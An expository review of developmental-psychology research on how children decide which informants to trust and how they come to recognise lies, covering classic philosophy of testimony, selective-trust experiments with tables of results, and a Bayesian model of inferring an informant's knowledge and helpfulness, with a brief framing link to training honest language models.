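# How Children Learn Whom and What to Believe from Few Corrections, and What This Implies for Honest AI

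## Learning from others with few corrections

In philosophy and psychology, testimony is anything that someone else tells or shows a learner. Children get most of what they know this way. A four-year-old can learn her date of birth, that Australia exists and that germs make people ill only from other people, and she learns the names of the things in front of her from them too. So she has to work out which informants to believe (an informant is a person, device or document that supplies testimony) and, eventually, when to tell the truth herself. Adults give her little direct instruction on either. The people who build language models, which are programs that produce text after training on enormous quantities of it, face similar problems. The training text comes from sources of very uneven quality, and nobody can mark more than a small fraction of a model's output as honest or dishonest.

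Relying on other people is mostly worthwhile. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that others are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't, so we would benefit from relying on their competence even blindly. But their interests seldom match ours exactly, and a lie will sometimes serve those interests better than the truth.

### Reid and Hume

In 1764, Thomas Reid argued that God gave people a natural disposition to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought we are entitled to act on both without first checking whether a speaker is reliable. He also argued that we don't learn from experience to believe people. If we did, belief would grow stronger with experience, but it is strongest in small children and experience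 weakens it.

David Hume had argued the opposite in his 1748 essay on miracles. He thought that we believe witnesses because we have observed that reports usually match the facts, and that we should trust them only as far as that record supports. Philosophers now call this position reductionism. It holds that a belief from testimony counts as knowledge only if the hearer has other grounds, from perception or inference, for accepting the testimony.

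On Hume's view, a three-year-old would have to build a record of people's reliability by comparing their reports with the facts, which she can't do for reports about Australia or germs. She would also have to understand the reports, in a language she learned from the people whose reliability is in question. David Lewis and Donald Davidson argued that a shared language could not exist unless people mostly used it truthfully, and later defenders of Reid have used this argument to justify trusting people before having any evidence of their reliability.

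Experiments can't settle the part of this dispute about what entitles a hearer to claim knowledge, but they can test what hearers do. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told adults that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. The adults read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and the experimenters distracted them during some of the signals. Afterwards, distracted participants tended to remember false sentences as true. This suggested that the mind accepts a statement first and needs extra effort to reject it, roughly as Reid would have predicted. But the participants had no reason to care whether these sentences were true. When Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with sentences whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance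 disappeared. The adult evidence for built-in credulity is therefore weaker than it first seemed, although young children do tend to believe what people tell them.

### Watchful hearers or honest speakers

Sperber and colleagues take a position between blind trust and Hume's demand for a track record. They propose that humans have a set of mental processes, which they call epistemic vigilance, that check communicated information for error and deceit. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to barge into us but still keep track, mostly without noticing, of where everyone is heading.

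Their argument is evolutionary. Hearers listen to learn something true, but speakers talk to produce some effect in the hearer, and a falsehood will sometimes produce it better. If hearers lost more than they gained, they would stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people have gone on talking, hearers must be adjusting their trust well enough to gain more than they lose.

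Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that hearers benefit from testimony overall but disputes that their vigilance is the main reason. Michaelian distinguishes looking out for deception, called bare vigilance, from detecting it. Research on lie detection has found only a few weak behavioural signs of lying, and people are poor at spotting liars, so something else must keep testimony reliable. Michaelian proposes that speakers mostly tell the truth. Vigilance then plays a minor part, as slow, deliberate checking that hearers do only when something seems off. It works well on those occasions but takes too much effort to do all the time.

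The value of catching lies depends on how common they are. Suppose a share *b* of all statements are lies, and a hearer catches a share *d* of the lies without ever rejecting a true statement. Lies then make up *b*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *bd*) of what she accepts. With invented numbers, if one statement in twenty is a lie and she catches half the lies, their share falls from 5% to about 2.6%. This helps, but she would have accepted few lies anyway because the speakers are mostly honest. If four statements in ten are lies, the same skill reduces the share from 40% to 25%, and a hearer without it would be in real difficulty.

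Sperber and colleagues counter that speakers may be honest partly because they expect scrutiny. Michaelian rejects this too. The point is hard to settle by observation, since lies would be rare on either account. For children, it matters more that Michaelian's argument covers only vigilance against dishonesty. It leaves open how well hearers guard against incompetence, so a child who is very bad at spotting liars could still keep good track of who gets things wrong.

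### How often adults correct children

In a classic 1970 study of grammar, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval and disapproval depended on whether a child's sentence was true, not on whether it was grammatical. One mother approved the ungrammatical "He a girl" because the person was a girl. A parent corrected a grammatical statement that Walt Disney was on television on Tuesday, because it was on another day. Brown and his co-workers found it mildly paradoxical that children who are corrected for truth rather than grammar grow up to speak grammatically but are not especially truthful.

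Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, replicated the result with 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs at each age from two to five, but also found that parents are somewhat sensitive to grammar. Parents may be giving hints that a count of "yes" and "no" would miss. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, accordingly widened the definition of negative feedback beyond outright disapproval to include repetitions and requests for clarification when they studied the mothers of four two-year-olds.

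Parents do correct children on matters of fact, but not often. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, examined 166 transcripts of everyday talk at home between mothers and children aged two to six, and coded the first ten questions the mother asked in each. The children gave 732 relevant answers.

| Mother's response to the answer | Number | Share of all answers |
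|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 506 | 69% |
| Confirmed it | 144 | 20% |
| Asked again, neutrally | 56 | 8% |
| Said it was wrong | 26 | 4% |

Most of these answers were presumably fine. Of the answers that did get a follow-up, the coders could verify 84 as right or wrong, and 20 of those were wrong. Mothers said so in 65% of the 20 cases and repeated the question in the rest. The 65% excludes wrong answers that got no follow-up, so mothers probably rejected a smaller share of all errors.

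A repeated question can carry information of its own. Bonawitz and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let α be the probability that a knowledgeable adult confirms a right answer and β the probability that she rejects a wrong one. If she otherwise just asks again, then a second "which one is it?" multiplies the odds that the child was wrong by (1 − β)/(1 − α). An adult who confirms more readily than she rejects has α greater than β, so her neutral question counts against the answer. The mothers confirmed 92% of the verified right answers and rejected 65% of the wrong ones, which gives 0.35/0.08, or about 4.5. A child choosing between two equally likely answers should then put the chance that she was wrong at roughly 80%. (Only twelve neutral questions lie behind that estimate, so it is rough.)

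Preschoolers behave as if they know something like this. In Bonawitz and colleagues' first experiment, four- and five-year-olds watched an experimenter confirm another adult's right answers and only question the wrong ones. The children then guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and she asked in a neutral tone whether that was their final guess. When she had looked under the cups beforehand, 14 of 22 children switched, compared with 7 of 22 when she had made a point of not looking. In a second experiment without the demonstration, 12 of 18 switched when she had looked and 6 of 18 when she hadn't. The samples are small and both results only narrowly reach statistical significance, but they agree. Children can take a neutral question as a correction, even though no coder would count it as one.

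### Lies, and what a child must grasp to recognise them

One might expect parents to correct their children's lies. Anne Wilson, Melissa Smith and Hildy Ross (2003) recorded families at home in 90-minute sessions spread over two years. According to *Predicting Deception in Preschoolers*, a thesis that summarises their results, two-year-olds lied about once every five hours and older children about once every two hours. Kennedy-Moore (2015), in *Why Kids Lie and What to Do About It*, gives figures from what appears to be the same research. She writes that 96% of the children lied at some point, four-year-olds every two hours on average and six-year-olds every hour. Over a twelve-hour waking day, that is about six lies at age four and twelve at age six. These counts include only lies that a listener could recognise from a recording, so the real numbers may be higher.

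Wilson, Smith and Ross also noted that parents seldom addressed the lie itself. Sometimes they disputed the statement or dealt with the misdeed the child was covering up. A child who hears "you did hit him" learns that her parent didn't believe her, and perhaps that hitting is wrong, but she doesn't necessarily learn that lying was a separate offence.

Setoh, Low and colleagues (2023), in *Parenting by Lying*, describe how parents who preach honesty commonly lie to their children to steer their feelings or behaviour. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* cites a figure of 84% for parents in the United States, and an older account of Mayan farmers in southern Mexico who told their children about imaginary rabid animals to stop them wandering off. So a child can't learn to be honest simply by copying the adults around her.

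To understand what a lie is, a child needs to understand that someone can believe, and act on, something untrue. This is called false-belief understanding, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test of it in 1983. In the test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to another while he is away. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Most three-year-olds point to where it is now, as though Maxi must know what they know. To pass, a child has to set aside her own knowledge and point to the cupboard where Maxi left it.

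Children usually manage this at about four. In *Children as Liars and Targets of Lies*, Knapp, McGlone and colleagues say that a coherent "theory of mind", the wider understanding that other people have minds and perspectives of their own, emerges between three and five. The boundary isn't sharp. In one experiment they describe, a puppet hid treasure and left tracks to it, and some children of two and a half wiped out the tracks and laid new ones to an empty container. Other researchers found a few children under three who understood the idea of creating a false belief, but they needed prompting and rarely foresaw what the searcher would come to think.

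The test matters here because someone who makes an honest mistake has a false belief, whereas someone who lies is trying to give another person a false belief. A child who can't yet represent false beliefs has little basis for telling the two apart, since both statements are untrue. If an adult tells her "that's a lie", she may well take it to mean only "that's wrong".

### What "little feedback" can mean

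The technical term "sparse feedback" means few explicit corrections compared with the number of claims a learner must judge or make. A correction is explicit when someone tells the learner that a belief, a choice of informant or a statement was wrong. People who say that children learn from little feedback sometimes mean something very different.

Learning from few examples is different from learning from few corrections. A child who remembers a new word after hearing it once has learned from a single example, whether or not anyone ever corrected her. Children learning grammar hear many thousands of example sentences but get few corrections.

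"Few corrections" may also mean few checks of any kind, which is a much harder situation. A child who knows the word "ball" and hears a stranger call a ball a shoe can score the claim as wrong, even if nobody corrects the stranger or tells her anything. Every familiar thing he names adds to his track record, the set of his past claims that she could score as right or wrong. Psychologists rely on this when they have two speakers name familiar objects, one rightly and one wrongly, and see which of them a child believes about a new one. The child gets no explicit corrections, but she can check the speakers on every object she can name. If the stranger talks instead about a country she has never heard of, she has neither corrections nor checks, and the victim of a successful lie is in the same position.

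Machine-learning researchers use a measure called sample efficiency, which is the performance a learner gains per labelled example, meaning a case that comes with the right answer. A learner that goes from 50% to 80% correct on ten labelled examples gains three percentage points per example, while one that needs three hundred examples for the same improvement gains a tenth of a point. Gains usually shrink as examples accumulate, so a fair comparison needs the same starting score and the same number of examples. The measure also leaves out what the learner knew beforehand. The child with the ball used no labels in judging the stranger, but she had already spent a couple of years learning what things are called.

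## Rating an informant by what one already knows

A child who notices a stranger calling a ball a shoe may still believe him when he names something she has never seen. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tested this with three- and four-year-olds in *Trust in Testimony*, and their method has since become the standard way to study how children choose between informants.

### The two-informant experiment

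In a typical version, the child watches short films of two women, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts a spoon in front of them and asks each what it is. One says "spoon" and the other says "duck". The first woman also names a bottle, a brush and a doll correctly, while the second calls them an apple, a plate and a cup. The experimenter may repeat both names and ask which one the child thinks is correct, but nobody tells the child which woman made the mistakes.

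The man then brings out something the child can't name, such as the rubber flapper from a toilet cistern. Before the women speak, the experimenter asks the child which of them she would like to ask about it (the ask question). One woman then calls the object a "fep" and the other a "riff", and the experimenter asks the child what she thinks it is (the endorse question). Both words are invented, so a child who ignored the earlier naming should pick each woman about half the time. Psychologists call a consistent preference for the more accurate woman selective trust. Many experiments also ask the child who was good at naming things (the explicit judgement question).

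In *Trust in Testimony*, the children who correctly identified the good or the bad speaker in two separate tasks went on to accept new names from the good one, while those who mixed the speakers up chose indiscriminately. Koenig and Harris (2005) then ran three experiments with 119 children, reported in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one, but three-year-olds didn't. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted not knowing them.

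Koenig and Harris suspected that false-belief understanding was the reason. A three-year-old can grasp that someone doesn't know a word, but a confident wrong name usually comes from a false belief, which most three-year-olds can't yet understand. Another possibility was that the three-year-olds had lost track of which woman was which.

### One error or many

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, tested both explanations. They made the women easier to tell apart by keeping them in the same seats and referring to them by shirt colour, and each woman named four familiar objects instead of three. They also varied how often each woman was right. In the first experiment, 20 children of each age each saw three pairs of women. In the second, 22 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds each saw two pairs. The table gives the share of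 choices that went to the better informant, so .50 is chance.

| Accuracy of the two informants | Errors out of four | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% v. 0% | 0 v. 4 | .70 | .67 | .84 | .88 |
| 75% v. 0% | 1 v. 4 | .61 | .50 | .85 | .80 |
| 100% v. 25% | 0 v. 3 | .65 | .68 | .79 | .80 |
| 75% v. 0% (second experiment) | 1 v. 4 | .58 | .55 | .72 | .69 |
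| 75% v. 25% (second experiment) | 1 v. 3 | .49 | .51 | .53 | .62 |

With easier conditions, three-year-olds did show selective trust, but only when one of the women had been perfect. The women differed by three errors in both the 75% v. 0% pair and the 100% v. 25% pair, so a child who was just bad at noticing differences should have done about equally well on each. Instead, three-year-olds chose at random once the better woman had made a single mistake. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds consider every speaker trustworthy until she makes an error and untrustworthy after that, so they have no reason to prefer either woman if both have made errors. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected when the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering, because they thought neither was good at it.

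This conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. Neither experiment directly tested it by pairing a perfect informant with one who had erred once. The second experiment also had children rate each woman separately as good or not very good. In the 75% v. 25% condition, three-year-olds called the woman with one error good about 70% of the time and the woman with three errors good about 28% of the time. If one error were enough for them to distrust someone, they should have rated both women badly. Pasquini and colleagues admit that their theory can't explain why three-year-olds could identify the better woman. Children this age may notice more about a speaker's accuracy than they use when deciding whom to believe.

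Four-year-olds preferred the better woman in every condition of the first experiment. They could have counted errors or followed two cruder rules, trusting anyone who is always right and distrusting anyone who is always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues added the 75% v. 25% condition because neither rule helps there. Four-year-olds still endorsed the better woman's names slightly more often than chance and usually said that she had been better, although they didn't ask her more often. So they seem to keep some kind of count, but a difference of two errors is close to the limit of what they can use.

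A child might count only a speaker's errors, or she might track the proportion of the speaker's claims that are wrong. We can't tell which she does from the experiments because every woman named four objects. Pasquini and colleagues suggest comparing someone who gets four of eight names wrong with someone who gets four of four wrong. A child who counted only errors would trust them equally. Outside the laboratory, she would also come to distrust whoever talked to her most, usually a parent, because that person would have made the most errors.

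Four-year-olds do worse when informants differ in how wrong they are than when they differ in how often they are wrong. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (2021) pooled four studies of the first kind, with 374 children. Four-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant 51% of the time and accepted that informant's answer 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Seven-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant 80% of the time but accepted that informant's answer only 59% of the time.

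The false-belief explanation fared badly. Pasquini and colleagues showed the children in their first experiment a crayon box that turned out to contain candles, and asked what a friend who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Once they controlled for age, the answers didn't predict selective trust. Eighteen children got all these questions wrong, yet they averaged 19.7 points out of 30 on the questions about the women, where guessing would give 15. A child can apparently mark a speaker down without understanding that the speaker holds a false belief. (The crayon-box test was unusually hard for this group, and another study did find a link, so the matter isn't closed.)

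### Credit for being right

If three-year-olds trust everyone to begin with, being right shouldn't raise their opinion of a speaker. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, tested this with 131 children by including a woman who made no claims the children could judge right or wrong. When shown a spoon, she only said something like "Let me look at that". One group of children compared her with a woman who was always right, and another compared her with a woman who was always wrong. A third group saw the usual pair, one woman who was always right and one who was always wrong.

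Three-year-olds avoided the woman who made errors just as well as four-year-olds did. They chose the neutral woman over her on 64% of ask questions and 66% of endorse questions. But they did not reliably prefer a woman who had been right to a neutral one. They chose the accurate woman on 50% of ask questions and 61% of endorse questions, while four-year-olds chose her on 73% and 75%. Three-year-olds seem to take accuracy for granted and react only to errors, while four-year-olds seem to give credit for accuracy as well.

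This looks more like Reid's account of small children than Hume's, though Corriveau and colleagues point out that children may have built their initial trust from earlier experience with accurate adults, as Hume would have expected. The evidence for the age difference is not very strong. Each group had only about 20 children of each age, and the test of whether the gap between the ages varied across the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = .07).

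### How little evidence is enough

Stanka Fitneva and Kristen Dunfield gave participants only one answer from each informant to judge by. According to Medical Xpress' *A single interaction affects the way a child seeks information, study finds* (2010), which carried their university's announcement, two people on a screen answered a question, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Participants could then ask only one of them a second question. Adults and seven-year-olds chose the person who had been right. Four-year-olds did so only when the question was worded in certain ways, and they generally needed more than one encounter.

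This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one error is enough for a three-year-old, since it would be odd if younger children needed less evidence. Young children may notice a single error easily but need repetition to remember who made it.

Corriveau and Harris (2009) had three- and four-year-olds watch one informant name things correctly and another name them wrongly, then tested the children again up to a week later. Both age groups still preferred the accurate informant, even if nobody had asked them to say which one that was. So hearing a handful of familiar names, with no corrections, can affect whom a child believes for at least a week.

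### How far a record extends

Someone who is bad at naming dogs may still know what a kitchen tool is called. In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal (2011) asked whether children limit their judgement of a person's knowledge to the subject it was based on. In their first study, 32 three- and four-year-olds met two women, Jenny and Kate. The experimenter said that Jenny was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. When the women looked at pictures of dogs, Jenny gave the breeds ("That's a Basenji dog") and Kate described what anyone could see ("That's a brown dog"). Half the children then chose between the women's names for new dogs, and the other half chose between their names for unfamiliar artefacts.

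In the second study, with 32 other children, Jenny knew nothing about dogs and called every dog a cat ("That's a Basenji cat"). Kate made remarks such as "That's a nice one", which the children couldn't judge as right or wrong. Koenig and Jaswal analysed the children who could say which woman knew more about dogs or which knew less.

| Who the children preferred | About dogs | About artefacts |
|---|---|---|
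| Dog expert over novice | 64% | 44% (no different from chance) |
| Neutral speaker over one who was bad at dogs | 65% | 67% |

Children did not favour Jenny on artefacts when she was an expert on dogs, but when she was incompetent about dogs, they trusted her less on both dogs and artefacts. Koenig and Jaswal compare this with adults' tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good. Hermes et al. (2018) also interpret the evidence as showing that, outside an informant's own field, children tend to avoid incompetent informants but not to seek out experts.

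If that is right, some other findings should be read differently. In Koenig and Harris's experiments, children who had heard speakers name objects also relied on how accurate those names were when the speakers showed them what new objects were for. They may have been avoiding the unreliable speaker rather than following the reliable one.

These results call for some caution. The experimenter told the children who knew about dogs, so they weren't relying only on their own scoring. Calling a dog a cat is a very basic mistake, and a child could reasonably doubt that speaker's command of other words. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 14 children. In an older study (Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett, 1994), four-year-olds tended to think an "animal expert" would know how a carburettor works, but they were answering a yes-or-no question about one person, so they had nobody else to prefer.

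### A familiar teacher who gets things wrong

Most of a child's informants are people she already knows. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested 61 children aged three to five, using film of a teacher from the child's own school and a teacher the child had never met. At first, children of all ages preferred their own teacher's names for new objects. The two teachers then named four familiar objects. For half the children, their own teacher got every name right and the stranger got every name wrong. For the other half, the roles were reversed. The table shows how often the children endorsed their own teacher's names before and after the teachers named the familiar objects.

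| Age | Own teacher right: before | After | Own teacher wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .64 | .61 | .66 | .57 |
| 4 | .63 | .93 | .68 | .52 |
| 5 | .71 | .88 | .79 | .15 |

Three-year-olds hardly changed their minds, whether their teacher had been right or wrong. Four-year-olds trusted her much more after she had been right, but were undecided after she had been wrong about everything. Only the five-year-olds switched to the stranger. Each group had only ten or eleven children, but the five-year-olds' switch is too large to be explained by the small group size.

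Every child correctly named all four familiar objects, so the wrong names hadn't misled the younger ones. A three-year-old could know that the brush was not a plate and still prefer the teacher who had just called it one.

Many of the children also forgot what had happened. Immediately after their teacher had got everything wrong, three-year-olds correctly answered 67% of the questions about who had been good at naming things. After four more films the figure was 27%, so they mostly chose the wrong person. Corriveau and Harris think children misremember events that don't fit their existing view of someone.

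Staying loyal to a teacher can be reasonable, because she has probably told the child many true things, and four strange mistakes in a film are weak evidence by comparison. A preference based on age alone is easier to reverse. Jaswal and Neely (2006) found that three- and four-year-olds start out trusting an adult over another child, but trust the child instead if the adult names things wrongly and the child names them correctly.

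### How robust the preference is

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust*, pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds in three meta-analyses. In the first, children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant. In the second, they showed a preference of similar size for informants with positive social characteristics, such as being attractive or belonging to the child's own group. The third covered experiments in which the more knowledgeable informant was less appealing. Four- to six-year-olds consistently preferred that informant, but three-year-olds did not.

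Children can make many bad choices between informants even when the effect is "medium-to-large". By convention, a medium effect is 0.5 standard deviations and a large one is 0.8. In Koenig and Jaswal's study, children preferred the dog expert on dogs with an effect of 0.66, but they still chose the novice more than a third of the time.

Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, analysed 63 papers on word learning, covering 6,525 children, most of them between two and five. They treated the three kinds of question separately and found that older children did better on ask questions and explicit judgements but not, overall, on endorse questions. Age explained about 8% of the variation between groups on the ask question and less than half a percent on the endorse question. Sobel and Finiasz suggest that the ask question is harder because the child must think about what each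 informant knows, whereas on the endorse question she only has to choose a name.

Tong and colleagues, by contrast, found that four-year-olds endorse knowledgeable informants more than three-year-olds do. The results seem to conflict because Sobel and Finiasz included experiments in which only one informant names the new object, and children of all ages did better than chance on those. When two informants gave conflicting names, as in the standard experiment, children under four were close to chance and older children were clearly above it. The two analyses therefore agree that the important change in the standard experiment comes at around four.

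The overall effect also looks reliable. Neither publication year nor sample size predicted the results. If researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, we would expect small studies to show larger effects than big ones, and they don't. It made no clear difference whether the informants were photographs, films, puppets or people in the room, although few studies used live informants for the ask question.

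### Tests with a stranger

*Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* describes a test with higher stakes than choosing between invented words. At school, 240 children aged three to six met an unfamiliar adult, who told them things the children knew to be true or false and then tried to get them to come along to another part of the grounds. Children were less willing to go with a woman who had been wrong than with one who had been right, and this difference grew with age. They were reluctant to go with a man whether or not he had been right.

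*The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments with 60 children each. A stranger entered a classroom where a child was alone, named the child's parents correctly or incorrectly, and offered the child a present from a car outside. The table shows how many children left with the stranger.

| Age and stranger | Parents' names right | Parents' names wrong |
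|---|---|---|
| 3–4, woman | 69% | 57% |
| 5–6, woman | 47% | one child |
| 3–4, man | 47% | 73% |
| 5–6, man | 27% | 7% |

Mou and colleagues report a significant effect of accuracy only for five- and six-year-olds with the woman. The younger children left more often with a man who got the names wrong, but with only about 15 children in each group, that may well be chance.

Scoring a stranger by what she knew protected the older children from a woman who didn't know their parents' names, but nearly half of them left with one who did. Her accuracy showed only that she had found out the names, which an abductor could also do. A track record on claims that a child can check is poor evidence about someone's intentions, and a deceiver can build one on purpose.

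Knowing a rule may have helped more. All 34 of the children recorded as refusing the man had learned not to leave with strangers, compared with 6 of the 23 who went with him. But the experimenters didn't assign children to learn the rule, so other differences between the two groups, such as age, could explain part of the gap.

### Remembering what the inaccurate speaker said

Selective trust describes which name a child chooses when she has to choose, though she may still remember the other one. Gangopadhyay and Peters (2025), in *The effect of speaker reliability on word learning in children*, tested this online with 20 children aged four to six. One speaker named six familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. Both speakers then named two new objects. The children saw the two new objects together and heard an instruction such as "Find the Peem".

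The children clicked on the right object 55% of the time for the accurate speaker's words and 61% for the inaccurate speaker's. Both figures were above the 50% expected from guessing, and they did not differ significantly. Yet 17 of the 20 children had correctly identified the inaccurate speaker. An earlier laboratory version by Gangopadhyay and Kaushanskaya (2022) had the same outcome. However, the children in the online version learned little from either speaker, so a sample of 20 was unlikely to reveal any but a very large difference.

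A child can remember a word in this sense without accepting it, because finding the peem only requires recalling which object someone called a peem. Sabbagh and Shafman (2009) found that preschoolers could often remember which object an ignorant speaker had called a "blicket", although they didn't use the word for it themselves. These children had stored the claim along with a reason to doubt it. If they later forgot the reason, as many three-year-olds forgot that their teacher had been wrong, they might well start using the word.

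## Working out why an informant was wrong

A child who remembers that a woman called a ball a shoe doesn't know why she did. The woman may not have known the word, or she may have known it and wanted to mislead. The reason affects what the child should make of the woman's next claim. If the woman is guessing, her name for a new object gives the child no information, but if she is deceiving, it is a sign that the object is called something else.

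*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) presents a mathematical model of how a child could tell these cases apart. The child in the model works out the right name, the informant's knowledge and the informant's intentions together.

### Inferring knowledge and helpfulness together

Let *s* be the right name for an object and *ℓ* the name the informant gives. Let *k* be 1 if the informant is knowledgeable and 0 if she isn't, and let *h* be 1 if she is trying to help and −1 if she is trying to mislead. By Bayes' rule,

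P(*s*, *k*, *h* | *ℓ*) ∝ P(*ℓ* | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each combination of a right name, a state of knowledge and an intention, the child multiplies the probability of that combination before the informant spoke by the probability that the informant would say *ℓ* if it were true. She then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

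The likelihood, P(*ℓ* | *s*, *k*, *h*), has two steps because people speak from what they believe, which may differ from the truth. If *b* is the name the informant believes to be right, then

P(*ℓ* | *s*, *k*, *h*) = Σ P(*ℓ* | *b*, *h*) × P(*b* | *k*, *s*), summed over every possible *b*

A knowledgeable informant always believes the right name. Any other informant believes one of the *n* possible names, each with probability 1/*n*. The name she then says depends on her intention. A helpful informant favours the name that will best lead the child to share her belief, and an unhelpful one favours names that will lead the child away from it. The child can't see what the informant believes, so she adds up the probabilities across all the possible beliefs.

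The same rule applies whether or not the child knows the object. If it is familiar, such as a ball, she already knows *s*, so the name she hears is evidence about the informant. If it is new, she uses what she has concluded about the informant to infer its name.

### A worked example

Suppose that an object has four possible names, that a helpful informant always says what she believes, and that an unhelpful one always says something else. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, use these likelihoods. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that people never change. There are then three kinds of informant a child could distinguish:

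- A knowing helper is always right.
- A knowing deceiver is always wrong.
- A guesser is right a quarter of the time.

Someone guessing among four names is right a quarter of the time, whether or not she means well. An unhelpful guesser avoids the name she has in mind, which is wrong three times out of four, and in those cases she picks the right name from the remaining three a third of the time, which gives a quarter overall.

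Suppose a child starts out giving each new person a 0.6 chance of being knowledgeable and a 0.6 chance of being helpful. The prior probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the knowing helper, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the knowing deceiver, and 0.40 for the guesser. One wrong label rules out the helper. The deceiver stays at 0.24 and the guesser falls to 0.40 × 3/4 = 0.30, which become 0.44 and 0.56 when scaled to sum to 1. After four wrong labels, the guesser's unscaled value is 0.40 × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.13, so the deceiver is more likely.

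| Prior for helpful | Labels so far | Knowing helper | Knowing deceiver | Guesser | Chance the next label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | .36 | .24 | .40 | .46 |
| 0.6 | One wrong | 0 | .44 | .56 | .14 |
| 0.6 | Four wrong | 0 | .65 | .35 | .09 |
| 0.6 | Three wrong, one right | 0 | 0 | 1 | .25 |
| 0.9 | None | .54 | .06 | .40 | .64 |
| 0.9 | One wrong | 0 | .17 | .83 | .21 |
| 0.9 | Four wrong | 0 | .32 | .68 | .17 |

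Being wrong every time is suspicious because someone who was guessing would sometimes be right by chance. An informant who gives even one right label among the wrong ones therefore can't be a deceiver, and the child should trust this informant more than one who was never right.

How a child explains an informant's mistakes depends heavily on the child's prior probability that the informant is helpful. If that prior is 0.6, deceit becomes more likely than ignorance after only two wrong labels. If it is 0.9, this takes seven, so the child attributes mistakes to ignorance for longer.

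Real people are less consistent than this, so the published model by Shafto and colleagues lets someone know or help on one occasion and not on the next. The child learns how often a particular woman knows and how often she tries to help. The child also has expectations about people in general, described by an average and a strength, where the strength works like a number of past observations. With an average of 0.6 and a strength of 1, one plainly unhelpful act lowers the child's estimate of how often a person helps to 0.30. With an average of 0.9 and a strength of 3, it lowers the estimate only to 0.68.

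This weakens the conclusions in the table. One right label no longer rules out that an informant is a deceiver, since a person who usually deceives may sometimes help. A run of errors is also weaker evidence against an informant. If nothing else in the example changes, an informant who has been wrong all four times has a 21% chance of being right next time, compared with 9% when people never change.

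### What the model fits

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four-year-olds' choices in four experiments. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, the informants differed in accuracy, and in Corriveau and Harris's, one informant was the child's own teacher. In the third, three adults agreed on which object had a certain name and a fourth disagreed. In the fourth, by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, the experimenter warned children that a puppet who knew where a sweet was hidden was a "big liar". The model fit best with priors of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, and its predictions correlated with the children's choices at *r* = 0.82.

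To get from beliefs to choices, Shafto and colleagues assumed that a child picks each informant with a probability proportional to that informant's chance of being right. With this rule, even the simple version with fixed types fits Pasquini and colleagues' data well. When one informant is always right and the other always wrong, it predicts that children will choose the better one 92% of the time. Four-year-olds deciding whom to ask did so 84% of the time. The prediction is 80% (79% observed) when a perfect informant is paired with one who is wrong three times out of four, 74% (72–85% observed) when an informant with one error is paired with one who is always wrong, and 50% (53% observed) when one informant has made one error and the other three.

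The fit is less impressive for the other two experiments with known informants. Shafto and colleagues chose the priors for the familiar teacher and the lying puppet by hand, to reflect what the children had experienced or heard. They set the puppet's helpfulness at 0.1, which made the model almost certain to predict that children would look under the other cup. When they fitted the model to only the accuracy data or only the agreement data, the overall correlation fell to 0.72 and 0.63, respectively.

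Still, the puppet example shows why a child needs to consider more than what an informant knows. She saw the puppet look under both cups, so she would trust it if she considered only its knowledge, but after the warning most four-year-olds did not follow the puppet's advice.

It is harder to say whether children suspect the women in the naming experiments of deceit, as the model implies they do after four errors in a row, because a child who thought a woman was joking, or just odd, would also prefer to ask someone else.

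### Do children lose faith in people's goodwill at four?

Three-year-olds kept following the puppet after the warning. Shafto and colleagues suggest that children this age expect people to be helpful so strongly that the warning makes little difference. The best-fitting prior for helpfulness was 0.9 with a strength of 3 for three-year-olds, and 0.6 with a strength of 1 for four-year-olds.

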